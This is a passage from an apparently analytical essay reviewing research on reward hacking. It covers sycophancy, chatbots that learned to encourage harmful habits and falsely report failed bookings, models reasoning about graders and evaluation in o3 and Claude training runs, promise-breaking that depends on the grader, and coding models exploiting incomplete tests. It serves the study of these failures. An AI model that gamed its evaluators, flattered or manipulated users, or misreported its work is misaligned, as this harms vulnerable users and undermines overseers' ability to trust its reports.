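Steady increases in exposure can make a series of models appear to cross a threshold if developers train every model for the same number of steps. The rule fitted by Lyu and colleagues predicts that visible gaming begins near step 67 at an exposure of 4, step 138 at 2, step 281 at 1 and step 574 at 0.5. The last two figures extend the rule below the exposures at which they saw exploitation. Suppose exposure doubles with each generation of models and every run lasts 300 steps. The model at 0.5 finishes with no visible gaming, the model at 1 begins to game just before the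 end, and the model at 2 games for more than half of its training. The underlying rate has risen steadily, and the apparent threshold would move if the developer trained each model for 600 steps instead.

Direct comparisons between model sizes show no sharp threshold so far. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions against the same weak judge. Larger policies earned higher marks from a panel of stronger judges. But the panel rejected a growing share of the points that the weak judge newly awarded during training, and this share grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that also process images, finds more gaming in smaller models. It also finds that the choice of training algorithm affects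 how efficiently a policy discovers a shortcut.

Experience with the largest models suggests the opposite. In a 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning "becomes harder as models advance". This is a developer's general judgement, and it does not separate the effect of capability from the effects of longer training or more complicated environments. Training alone can make a large difference. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models on identical tasks and found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had undergone extensive reinforcement learning, gamed the tasks substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3.

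Researchers could separate these explanations by taking the last model that appeared well behaved and training it for longer on the same tasks. If it began to game the evaluator at about the step predicted from its exposure, the length of the run would explain the apparent threshold. If it still did not do so after several times that many steps, while a slightly more capable model did almost at once, the case for a capability threshold would be much stronger.

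## Whether pretrained models already know their readers

The sudden version of the threshold argument needs a stage at which models begin to understand their raters well enough to exploit them. One reply is that language models passed any such stage before anyone rated their answers:

1. Predicting text well requires some model of the people who write it and the people they write for.
2. Language models have therefore had some model of their raters since before feedback training began.
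3. Feedback training has nonetheless mostly produced useful behaviour.
4. So no first moment of understanding is left to cause a sudden switch.

This *continuity reply* does not apply to policies trained from scratch, like the one that controlled the robot hand in 2017. But developers who train language models on human ratings nearly always start from a pretrained model.

### How much models infer about a reader

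A model can predict the next line of an email better if it can infer whether the writer is a schoolchild or a solicitor. Inferring who will read the email also helps, since people explain things differently to a beginner and a colleague. Web pages record some readers' reactions in replies, reviews and complaints. They contain far less about paid raters, who score chatbot answers according to a company's guidelines. The first premise is therefore plausible for readers in general, but pretraining may give a model only rough information about what a particular company's raters overlook.

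Chatbots can infer a good deal about the people they talk to. In *Language Models Model Us*, a project from the winter of 2023–24, GPT-3.5-turbo accurately inferred demographic facts about essay writers from their text alone. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested this on real users. Models guessed each user's personality and political views from earlier conversations, and the users rated most of the guesses accurate. The models did better on personality than on politics, where they often declined to guess.

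*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines inferences about users inside three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models real conversations and asked multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the person had been to university or meant harm. They then trained a small add-on to compress a model's internal state into 128 numbers and recover the same answers from them. Editing these numbers changed what the model inferred. In Llama-3.1-8B, 78% of the targeted answers flipped, compared with 13% after a random edit of the same size.

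The edits also changed behaviour. Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% of the same requests after the researchers shifted its inference about the user from hostile towards harmless. Changing the inferred gender had about as little effect as a random edit. Models therefore act on some of what they infer about their readers. However, using an inference to decide whether to trust someone is different from using it to win their approval, and developers may well want a model to consider a user's apparent intentions.

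Inferring who a reader is may also be easier than anticipating how they will respond. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested the second ability by having models write the user's next message. A model that anticipates its reader should write a message that reacts to the answer it just gave. This ability was mostly latent. When the researchers made the models' word choice more random, up to 22% of the messages were real follow-ups, and training aimed at collaboration raised the rate.

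Models trained as assistants may simply be bad at writing as users, though. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that simulated users built from pretrained models wrote more like real people than those built from instruction-tuned models, and were better at ending a conversation when a person would. Assistant training may therefore obscure a model of the reader that pretraining already produced.

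### Sycophancy before feedback training

Most of these experiments used models that had already had instruction tuning or feedback training, so they can't establish that the models had the knowledge before that training. The best-known evidence from pretrained models is about sycophancy and comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. In one of the paper's prompts, a user introduces herself as Alice, a language researcher who disagrees with the claim that most recent work in her field is on the wrong track. She then asks the assistant whether it agrees with the claim.

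The larger models strongly preferred the answer that matched the user's view. More surprisingly, the amount of RLHF made little difference, and the preference appeared even in models without any. The models also gave less accurate answers to people who seemed less educated. Many readers took these results as a sign that large models learn a tendency to please from pretraining alone.

The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that a pretrained model, given no other information about the "Assistant" in the text, would predict that this character shares the user's opinions. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy. The original GPT-3 model, davinci, agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Two fine-tuned versions, one of which OpenAI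 had trained without reinforcement learning, agreed more than 90% of the time in an earlier run.

Perez suggested that the two analyses might have measured different things. Nostalgebraist had averaged the probability that a model gave to the agreeing answer, whereas Perez and colleagues had counted how often that answer was the more likely one. Switching to the second measure made little difference. Another reader noticed that a few words were missing from the end of the prompt. Adding them raised davinci's agreement to 56.7% but slightly lowered a newer model's. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had worked on the gold-model experiments, then tested the pretrained version of GPT-4 and also got 56.7%.

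Later results did not settle the matter. Google DeepMind researchers found substantial sycophancy in large pretrained versions of PaLM, and more after instruction tuning. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found it in all five AI assistants it examined. The model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which increased some forms of sycophancy. Differences in the developers' training texts may explain part of the disagreement, since people on some websites mostly talk to those who share their views, while on others they mostly argue.

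This possibility also makes sycophancy a poor test of the second premise. A pretrained model that agrees with Alice may only be predicting that like-minded people talk to each other, without representing what would please her. A model that does not agree may have inferred her opinion correctly and predicted that a stranger might not share it.

Another weakness of tests that state the user's views outright, such as the Alice prompts, is that they may reveal little about how models respond to ordinary users. Holmov and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a user's traits from a model's internal state. Classifiers trained on prompts that stated the traits scored about 0.98 out of 1 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Models seem to represent stated traits differently from inferred ones.

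Direct comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning support the premise better. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) trained both kinds to infer from a question what the user wanted. The instruction-tuned models learned faster, but the final difference was fairly small. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, in Llama-3.1-8B. The ten early heads that contributed most to sycophantic agreement after instruction tuning were already active in the pretrained model, where their average effect was 0.051, compared with 0.116 after tuning. Choosing the heads that were strongest after tuning probably exaggerates the increase.

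So pretraining probably supplies much of a model's ability to infer what readers think and want, and later training strengthens it. But the threshold argument depends on a model accurately predicting the ratings that evaluators get wrong, and none of these experiments measured that in a pretrained model.

### Readers the model recognises

Some readers appear by name in the training text. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 280 user identities, each with a name, an email address and an affiliation or occupation. The tasks were unrelated to the user. In one, the model chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to act that way in reality. In another, it graded an answer.

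When the user was a well-known AI researcher, Claude graded slightly more harshly, and its stated confidence in its own choices fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The fall was 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic. Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several developers. Twenty-two expressed less confidence to her, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

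This could be a subtle way of pleasing her, since a safety researcher may like modest answers, or it could come from training text in which researchers like her discuss the limits of AI models. The shifts did not grow steadily from older models to newer ones, which fits the continuity reply. But the models' written reasoning mentioned the user less and less. GLM-4.6, an earlier model, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning about Askell, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Researchers who checked only the written reasoning would wrongly conclude that awareness of the reader was disappearing.

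### Davis and Wentworth on what pretraining anchors

Zack M. Davis, who wrote the dialogue between Simplicia and Doomimir, debated with Wentworth in its comments why pretrained models don't manipulate raters more often if they can predict their readers. In that exchange, Davis wrote as Simplicia and Wentworth wrote as Doomimir, though Wentworth added that he would not necessarily say all of Doomimir's lines himself.

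Wentworth's first example was the robot hand, whose training found a predictable error in its raters. Davis answered, as Simplicia, that the hand's policy had learned everything through reinforcement learning. By contrast, a language model gets most of its abilities from predicting text, and feedback training then adjusts it slightly while the KL penalty keeps it close to the pretrained model. When Davis asked GPT-4 how someone might get high ratings, it listed eight methods, and bribing the labellers was seventh. Yet GPT-4 did not try to bribe anyone. Davis expected some sycophancy, but thought that spontaneous threats or bribes would take a model very far from its pretrained behaviour.

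Wentworth replied that pretraining makes the problem worse. A model that has read the internet needs little further training to learn what people fall for, and nothing in pretraining favours policies that ignore this information. He also thought bribes were the wrong thing to look for. In a Boy Scout exercise, he and others had tried to talk their partners into opening a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed, and only two people succeeded. One handed over a real dollar, and Wentworth tricked his partner into thinking the exercise had ended. He inferred that a model that predicted its raters well would use tricks, which are hard to notice when they succeed.

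This answers the question about bribes well, but it makes his position harder to test. If good behaviour and undetected trickery look the same to raters, seeing no manipulation supports neither side. Wentworth accepted that researchers would need a better measure of quality than the ratings used in training. He had also heard from people who work with RLHF that larger models exploit rater mistakes more. Davis asked for details and pointed to the 2022 finding that policy size made little difference to over-optimisation.

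Davis later conceded that a model can stay close to web text and still be unsafe. The web contains plenty of reasoning about threats and promises, so a pretrained model has a non-negligible chance of producing them, and a KL penalty won't necessarily rule them out.

The size of the penalty has little to do with harm. If the starting model offers a bribe once in a million answers, the bribe has to score about 1.4 points higher than a common answer to become as likely at β = 0.1. But the starting model might admit its failures at a task half the time and gloss over them the other half. A policy that always glosses over them diverges from the starting model by only ln 2, or about 0.7, so it needs to raise the average rating by only 0.07 points to outweigh the penalty. The penalty therefore makes Davis's original prediction about bribes quite reasonable, but it gives hardly any protection against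 the tricks that Wentworth expects.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about more advanced agents. It shows that a KL penalty does not reliably control such an agent when the policy it must stay close to is purely predictive, like a pretrained language model.

Wentworth argued that RLHF is dangerous, but not that it fails suddenly, and one of his points fits the gradual view better than the sudden one. He argued that a model can learn to predict systematic rating errors piece by piece, long before it has a full model of the rater. If so, gaming can begin early and increase with each error the model learns, without requiring a threshold.

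### Feedback that rewards harmful answers

The continuity reply's third premise is broadly true. Feedback training turned models that continued text unpredictably into assistants that answer questions. But it can go wrong without any obvious change in what the model knows. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users found absurdly flattering. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the company blamed overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened the influence of other reward models. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but users rated it well in trials, so OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days.

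Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this kind of training under controlled conditions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already received safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round they collected conversations, trained the chatbot towards the answers that users liked most and away from those they liked least, and repeated the process. There were four settings:

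- People with a harmful habit or urge asked for support.
- People asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which they could not see.
- People asked whether to try something risky for the first time.
- People asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

At first, every simulated user could be won over by bad behaviour. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the method explored only by random sampling and the original model had almost always behaved well, except in the setting about risky actions. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

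The researchers then made the first setting more realistic by dividing the users into two groups. Some had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for encouraging their habits. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when the vulnerable group made up only 2% of users, the smallest share in the main results, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating everyone else appropriately.

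A KL penalty would do little to prevent this kind of targeting, because it averages over all users. Suppose the starting model encourages a vulnerable person's habit once in 10,000 answers, and the trained model does so every time. The divergence for that person is about 9.2. If such people make up 2% of users and the model behaves as before with everyone else, the overall divergence is only 0.18.

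Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect the change either. With 2% of users vulnerable, the chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's. Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

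The researchers got similar results when they did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible, so the chatbot may not have relied on what it had learned in pretraining about gullible people. Any recognisable difference between the groups may be enough for it to learn a separate habit for each, without predicting anyone's reaction. When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified encouraging a harmful habit by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes while planning to manipulate them. It seldom gave an openly harmful reason. Written reasoning can be misleading, so this does not rule out prediction, but the reasoning does not look like that of a model calculating how to get a better rating.

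Williams and colleagues point out that in conventional RLHF, a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can exploit only the mistakes that raters make on average. The main exception is when raters hold the conversations themselves and so reveal something about their views. Evidence that models can infer a user's politics or recognise a famous researcher is therefore most relevant to training on feedback from users.

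### From knowledge to use

The continuity reply is right that no model will suddenly discover that it has readers. Pretraining already gives models a good deal of information about people, and nothing in the reader studies suggests that this information increases sharply at some point. The threshold argument is therefore probably wrong for language models if it holds that a model's *first* understanding of raters triggers the switch.

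But the fourth step does not follow for the other versions. In Steinhardt's example, deception became worthwhile when the chance of success rose from 90% to 92%, which takes only a slightly better understanding of the raters. We would also expect feedback training to have been useful for years if models were still below such a threshold, so its good record is weak evidence that no threshold lies ahead. It is better evidence against the idea that knowing about readers automatically leads to manipulation.

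The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained changed within a few rounds because the researchers rewarded different behaviour. Nothing suggests that the chatbots had come to understand people better. If pretrained models already have much of the information they need to mislead raters, a change in the feedback could have large effects at any level of capability, and developers could not rely on a model being too ignorant to mislead raters.

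Researchers could test whether models' use of knowledge about their evaluators grows as steadily as the knowledge itself. They could take a series of pretrained models and measure how well each predicts the ratings of answers that people misjudge, then train every model on the same feedback and record how often it exploits those misjudgements. If prediction and exploitation both increased steadily across the series, the continuity reply would be right about behaviour as well as knowledge. If prediction improved steadily but exploitation jumped, the cause would have to lie in the incentives or in how training uses what the models already know.

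## Measured growth of reasoning about graders during training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If the model starts aiming to please its grader, testing successive checkpoints should show when and how quickly this happened. Several teams ran such tests in 2026. Some read what the model wrote before answering, some examined its internal activity, and one changed its beliefs about the grader to see whether its behaviour changed too.

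### Written reasoning in the o3 run

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied checkpoints from part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before OpenAI gave the model any safety training. They tracked *metagaming*, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario presented in the task. They gave the checkpoints hard engineering problems and alignment tests, which are invented situations with an incentive to lie, cheat or hide abilities.

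In the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on the engineering problems. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both, and it has also risen in more recent OpenAI runs.

Either a steady climb or a late jump could produce the figures of 2% and 20.6%. On one test, in which the model can falsify log entries to avoid a penalty, Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a steady increase in metagaming while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. Longer reasoning therefore does not explain why the model mentioned oversight more often.

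The increase also depended on the consequences of the model's score. In another test, the model learned that scoring above a certain level on a quiz would block its deployment, and it reasoned more about being evaluated as training progressed. When the researchers told it that scoring *below* that level would block deployment, they saw no significant increase. This makes it unlikely that the model had just learned to repeat a stock phrase everywhere.

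Misbehaviour did not rise in step with this reasoning. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its private survey answers, the rate of misaligned action fluctuated without a significant net change. In many other alignment tests it rose or stayed high. As far as OpenAI could observe, successful reward hacking in the training tasks remained very rare throughout. So a model can reason increasingly about its graders through a long stretch of training without gaming them much more often.

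Later alignment training had inconsistent effects. Between the last checkpoint of this stage and the released o3, metagaming on an impossible programming task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the quiz test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned action from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned action from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the released model had become honest in the log test for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

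During the run, the model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight, which the researchers noticed only after extensive manual reading. A simple count of words like "grader" would have missed some of the growth. Adding the new words to a monitor halfway through might have shown a sudden jump that never took place.

### The grader gap

A model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing about them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore used checkpoints from the same o3 run to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

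They did not simply state the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. In one transcript, the model decided to follow the users' preference on the grounds that this was what the graders would reward. The team changed the model's beliefs through further training instead:

1. They chose a harmless matter of programming style, such as double or single quotation marks, and two parties, such as the grader and the users.
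2. For each party, they had a language model write about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. In these documents the grader rewards double quotes and users prefer single ones.
3. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
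4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used double quotes.

A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the result the *grader gap*. For a style f, a grader G and another party D, it is

grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − rate of f (G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

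Suppose the first copy uses double quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%. The grader gap is then 40 percentage points. If the model followed users' preferences instead, the rates might be 30% and 70%, for a gap of −40 percentage points. A model with a strong habit of using double quotes might use them 90% of the time in both copies, for a gap of zero.

The second party removes an ambiguity. A model that learns only that the grader rewards double quotes might start using them either to please the grader or because it infers that users would like them too. In preliminary trials, Højmark and colleagues described one party at a time to models they had trained to please a known party. The models shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

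The researchers measured gaps in log-odds when averaging across styles, because a style that is already very rare or very common cannot move many percentage points. A rise from 2% to 10% counts as much on this scale as a rise from 50% to about 84%.

The experiment covered four checkpoints, three matters of style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU regulations. This required 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the other three parties grew from the first checkpoint to the last. The gaps among those other parties changed comparatively little. Training therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to whatever authority its documents described.

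The growth varied between tasks. On two of the sets, the gap rose at nearly every checkpoint. On two others the evidence was mixed, and in tasks built around an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader had gained on users at all was only 17%. Four checkpoints are too few to rule out a sudden jump, even where the gap kept rising. The variation between tasks is some evidence against a single switch that affects all tasks at once, although the copies may also have recalled the documents less often on some tasks.

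### Honesty that depends on the grader

Programming style is morally neutral, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure with honesty in its place. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found that it could finish the task only by using it.

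| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so documents describing a grader that rewards completion changed little. Documents describing a grader that rewards honesty made the model keep its promise nearly every time, even though they also described OpenAI's leadership as preferring completion. The results were similar in a version of the log-falsification test.

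This is the most direct evidence so far that a policy can move towards satisfying raters during ordinary reinforcement learning. A policy that was just doing the task would not change its honesty based on what it believed the grader wanted. But the honesty experiment used only the early and late checkpoints, so the gap could have grown from 16 points to 78 steadily or all at once.

### Checks on the measurement

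To check whether the method would favour graders with any model, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known dispositions. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. For the grader-pleasing version, the gap between the grader and users on one matter of style was 81 points.

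On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The original model had also favoured the grader, and the training moved it towards users on all four sets. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model, which is what the claim about the o3 run concerns, than at establishing which party the model favours overall.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, supplied two more models that it had trained to hack their programming tests. The average grader gap on one matter of style was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood had separately formed the impression that training had affected the gpt-oss-120b model more strongly.

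Better recall of the documents probably accounts for part of the growth in the o3 run. Among the longest fifth of answers on ten of the task sets, the relevant preferences were mentioned in about 1% of the early checkpoint's answers and about 11% of the late one's. The gap between the grader and each other party still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%, when only answers that recalled the preferences correctly were counted. But this is a weak check, because on those ten sets the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers.

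The researchers also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If they found no grader gap in a new model, they could not be sure whether the model was indifferent to graders or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

### Internal signs of grader awareness in Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes a search for unwritten reasoning about graders in transcripts of programming tasks from training. The researchers used a tool that describes in words a model's internal activity at one point in a text. They applied it at 50 random points in each transcript and used a Claude model to judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. Most of this awareness was passive, meaning that the model registered that it would be graded. In some cases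 the model was considering how to make its actions look good to the grader.

Both kinds became more common over training in the tasks that Anthropic considered most open to grader exploitation, with a larger rise in passive awareness. A monitor that read only the written reasoning also flagged more episodes as training went on, but far fewer than the internal tool did. The internal tool sometimes produces made-up content, although a simpler method of reading internal activity supported its results. Anthropic studied a somewhat different version of the model from the one it released, and is not confident that the released model developed in the same way.

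Grader awareness had some effect on how the model presented itself. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with graders, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct or declared that it was following instructions. Its reward also fell, but the researchers saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. They found little grader awareness in transcripts of the model's real use inside the company.

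Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reported no comparable rise. This time the researchers counted written references to a grader, excluding tasks whose prompts mentioned one. In long, multi-step programming tasks, the model referred to a grader in most episodes from the very start of reinforcement learning, and the rate stayed fairly constant. In alignment-related tasks, the rate was about 5% at the end of training.

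Anthropic compared episodes of similar length because the model mentioned graders more in longer episodes, and episode length changed during training. Otherwise, a change in length can be mistaken for a change in the model's behavior. For example, a model might mention a grader in 60% of long episodes and 20% of short ones. If the share of long episodes rises from 30% to 70%, the overall rate rises from 32% to 48%, even though the rate for each length stays the same.

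Despite the flat line, the habit may have grown in pretraining or another earlier stage, which records that begin with reinforcement learning would not show. The same model cheated successfully in its training tasks at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model. Even a very capable model can therefore reason about graders often and still do little gaming.

Much of the other evidence on 2026 models consists of single measurements. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. They also cite the independent evaluator METR, which detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. A single measurement cannot show whether a model reached that level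 gradually, and METR measured cheating rather than awareness of the grader.

### From judging answers to exploiting the tests

In the o3 and Claude runs, either successful reward hacking stayed rare or the researchers were not tracking it. Beigi and colleagues studied runs in which it became dominant, and they measured more often. As their programming models trained on an incomplete set of tests, they asked each checkpoint three questions about a fixed collection of programs: whether a program solved its task, whether an incomplete set of tests would accept it, and how it might pass such tests while failing the task. Two other language models scored the answers.

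In the 14-billion-parameter model, the ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' cut-off near step 27, the ability to predict acceptance near step 47, and the ability to explain the gap between the two near step 103. Sustained hacking, which they defined as hacking in at least 25% of answers at two checks in a row, began near step 164. Internal signs of the three abilities appeared near steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly before the abilities showed in the model's answers.

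The questions partly determine this order, since a model can hardly explain how a bad program passes the tests unless it can tell that the program is bad. They also direct the model's attention to the tests, so the answers show what it knows when asked, not what it considers while working. Even so, the knowledge and the behaviour developed at very different speeds. When the model discussed programs that passed the tests without solving the task, it acknowledged the failure in 11% of cases at step 40, 34% at step 80, 52% at step 140 and 74% at step 200. Hacking stayed uncommon for most of that time, then reached 25% of answers near step 164, about 40% near step 180 and eventually roughly 65%.

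This resembles the scenario that dsj described in a comment on Cotra's essay, in which skills improve smoothly and behaviour changes late and quickly. Unlike in that scenario, measuring the skills gave warning of the change. Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score and looked at checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of answers. Twenty steps later, those with low scores hacked in about 5% of answers and those with high scores in 37%.

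They also suppressed the internal activity associated with the three abilities. This lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected the model's programming accuracy when no evaluator was involved. The abilities therefore contributed to the hacking, though suppressing them also led to more ordinary failures.

### When the evaluator changes

At step 180, when the hacking rate was about 40%, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and continued training them under different rewards, without telling them about the change. Some copies faced tests that left only one of the three known loopholes open. Within 60 steps, 49% to 61% of their answers exploited it. Their ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before they began to use it more.

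The researchers trained another copy on the complete tests, which had none of these loopholes. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the copy's score on the three questions barely changed. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the faulty tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Only random rewards returned the score to roughly its starting level.

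So training on an accurate evaluator stopped the model from exploiting the tests without removing its knowledge of how to do so. But that knowledge may not be the main reason hacking returned so fast. A model that still hacks in 3% of its answers is rewarded for hacking immediately, so the rule that ties the onset of gaming to exposure would predict a quick return even if the model understood nothing about its tests.

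### Comparisons between model sizes

None of these results isolates the effect of model size. Some evidence suggests that the ability to recognise tests grows predictably with size. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Maheep Chaudhary and others whose title states its conclusion, *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open-weights large language models*. Such growth would fit the view that what models know increases gradually, but it would not show when models start to use this ability.

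Beigi and colleagues report a scale threshold based on three hacking rates. With the same tests and amount of training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model ended at 8%, the 7-billion model at 48% and the 14-billion model at 65%. They give no result for the 32-billion model in this comparison.

The three results are compatible with a smooth curve that flattens slightly, although the first increase looks abrupt. The 7-billion model is nearly five times as large as the smallest one. If the log-odds of hacking rose linearly with the logarithm of model size between those two, a 3-billion model would hack in about 20% of its answers. Extending that line to 14 billion parameters gives a rate of about 73%, somewhat above the actual rate. Only testing models between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters could establish whether there is a real jump. The smallest model might also have hacked more with longer training.

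Size also does not determine how much a model uses what it knows. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned ones scored higher on the three questions than the others. Instruction-tuned Llama 3 scored highest of any model in these comparisons, with 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Yet it hacked in only 48% of its answers, less than the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the hacking.

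## How people in organisations learn to game their evaluators

Cotra compares a model that games its ratings to students, employees and politicians, who also learn what their assessors reward. Economists and education researchers have measured how quickly people do this. Gaming grew over several years in some organisations and appeared within weeks in others, and some people even falsified the results.

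### Slow drift on a familiar test

A large, high-poverty city school district in the United States switched from one commercial achievement test to another in 1987. It published each school's results, and people there saw the stakes as high. For *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave the old test again in 1990 to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools. Scores are in grade equivalents, which count a school year as ten months. A score of 3.7 is typical of a pupil seven months into third grade, about when the district held its tests.

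| Median school | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed, then recovered, with much of the rise coming in the first year. But pupils in 1990 scored four months lower on the old test than pupils had in 1986. Scored against newer national norms, the 1990 result on the old test was 3.7, the same as the district's first result on the new one. Three years of rising scores had apparently produced no improvement that carried over to a test the schools no longer prepared for, though the comparison is rough because the two tests did not cover identical material. In reading, scores on the new test hardly recovered, so familiarity with a test does not always raise scores.

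Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, objects that the evidence comes from an unnamed district with unnamed tests, and blames lax test security for the inflated scores. Koretz and colleagues had promised the district anonymity, so nobody can easily check their results. But a few weeks after the official test, they gave some pupils a different version of it, and the scores differed by no more than one month of schooling, which counts against leaked questions as the main cause.

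Hoff (2000) reports that scores on a new test usually start low, rise quickly for a couple of years, level off and later decline. Daniel Koretz called this pattern "pretty much universal". In England and Wales, 44% of English entries earned a grade C or above in 1988, when pupils first sat the GCSE, a school-leaving exam, and 58% did in 1994. Newton, in *What is the Sawtooth Effect?*, warns against assuming a single cause for such rises, since pupils may also have learned more.

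This kind of drift can happen without anyone cheating or even intending to game the test. A teacher who has seen three years of exam papers naturally spends more time on the topics that come up. This makes the scores less informative, and researchers may not anticipate it. Ho and Polikoff (2025) stress in their handbook chapter *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* that evidence of a test's accuracy from low-stakes conditions is inadequate once schools are held accountable for the results.

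### Quick adaptation to a known schedule or rule

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a threatened fish, every September while it breeds. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, ran a randomised trial of inspections during the 2015 ban. It covered 106 circuits, groups of stallholders who move together between street markets. Inspectors visited some circuits on a fixed schedule and others on varying days. They confiscated any hake they caught a seller with and fined the seller $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers also sent shoppers who posed as ordinary customers and asked for hake.

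Unpredictable inspections lowered the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points, compared with the change in circuits with no intervention. Predictable inspections lowered it by only 6 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. The same sellers sold more hake at markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not covered before.

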